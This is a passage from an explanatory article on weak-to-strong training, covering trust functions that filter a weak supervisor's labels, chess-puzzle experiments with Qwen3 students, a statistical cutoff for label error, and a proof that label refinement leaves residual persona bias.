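Training on the most trusted labels, 98% of which were right, was nearly as good as training on true ones. For the Qwen3 students, training on randomly chosen weak labels achieved most of the possible gain, which is the situation EleutherAI describes. For OLMo2 13B, it achieved only about an eighth of the possible gain.

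All the methods in this comparison trained on the same number of examples, so the trust filter could choose from a larger pool without giving the student less data. EleutherAI's filters, by contrast, shrank the training set.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that the filter favors easy examples in their chess tests, where each puzzle has a difficulty rating and the label is the best move. To separate the effect of easier puzzles from that of better labels, they drew random puzzles with the same distribution of difficulty as the trusted ones.

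| Student | Random weak labels | Random, same difficulty as trusted | Most trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Easier puzzles helped the two smaller students and slightly hurt the two larger ones. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that a strong student needs hard questions. But the trusted labels more than made up for this harm, even for the largest student.

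The true labels in this comparison belong to randomly selected puzzles, so the labels aren't the only difference. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the weak model's moves with the recorded best moves, the 14B student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the original moves. The advantage over random puzzles with true labels therefore comes mainly from which puzzles the filter selects, though the puzzles' difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

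A user still has to decide how many labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest setting the cutoff with a small set of true labels from the target task. For each possible cutoff, the user finds the share of wrong labels above it and adds a safety margin of

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of checked labels above the cutoff and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points. To keep the error rate below 10%, the user needs a cutoff above which at most 4.5% of the checked labels are wrong. The guarantee is exact only for a cutoff chosen in advance, and trying many of them weakens it. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' own test with a 10% limit, the procedure kept 16.1% of the labels, and their actual error rate stayed below 10%.

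Trust functions score each label on its own, which avoids a central weakness of the neighbor vote, where a group of similar mistakes can outvote the correct labels around it. Trust functions can still misjudge the whole group if the weak model's activations look the same when the model is right as when it is wrong.

They also need training data that resembles the task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the scores transferred well between benchmarks of the same format but worse between formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Similarly, when P(IK) was trained on ARC's science questions, it predicted whether the strong model would answer SciQ questions correctly with an AUROC of 0.89, but its AUROC on GSM8K's math problems was 0.48, no better than chance.

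Another difference is that P(IK) uses the strong model's activations, whereas a trust function uses the weak supervisor's. Weak-to-strong training imitates a situation in which the weak supervisor is a person, whose activations nobody can collect. In that situation, a trust function in its present form would apply only if a smaller model supplied the labels instead.

### When better labels still leave an error

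More data will not necessarily remove the errors that remain after relabeling. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove this for a theoretical model of finetuning in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They assume that the strong model mixes several latent concepts, such as different personas, in certain proportions, and that the desired model mixes the same concepts in different proportions. The weak labels reflect the desired proportions but contain the weak model's mistakes.

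In this setting, ordinary training on weak labels is inconsistent, so some error remains however much data there is. So is label refinement, in which the strong model sees examples with weak labels and then writes new answers itself. The refined answers follow

q_re(y | x) = Σ_k p(y | x, k) · q̂(k | x)

where p(y | x, k) is the strong model's distribution of answers under concept k, and q̂(k | x) is the weight it gives that concept after seeing the weak examples. The answers match the desired ones only if these weights are exactly right. Suppose the desired persona is polite, and the strong model starts with equal weights on a polite and a rude one. If the weak examples raise the weight on "polite" to 90%, a tenth of the new answers still come from the rude persona, whether the model writes a thousand answers or a million.

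This proof doesn't cover a neighbor vote, which doesn't use the strong model's answers. Under conditions Gao and colleagues describe, such as symmetric noise, a vote approaches the best possible accuracy. Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary weak-to-strong training can also be consistent under other assumptions. But their result shows that a more accurate set of labels can still contain a bias that more examples won't remove. A neighbor vote can have the same problem when label errors are clustered.

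They propose a consistent alternative that identifies the strong model's concepts from the strong model's own outputs and uses the weak labels only to decide which concepts are wanted. In a small experiment, they grouped GPT-4o-mini's answers by similarity, found the group closest to the weak model's answers, and finetuned GPT-4o-mini on that group alone. The finetuned model adopted the desired persona without losing accuracy. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly, and training directly on the weak answers lowered accuracy.

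The student never trains on the weak answers in this procedure, so their individual mistakes matter less. But the strong model's answers have to form separate groups that correspond to the concepts. Personas are an easy case because a persona affects the wording of almost every sentence. Somerstep and colleagues say their procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.
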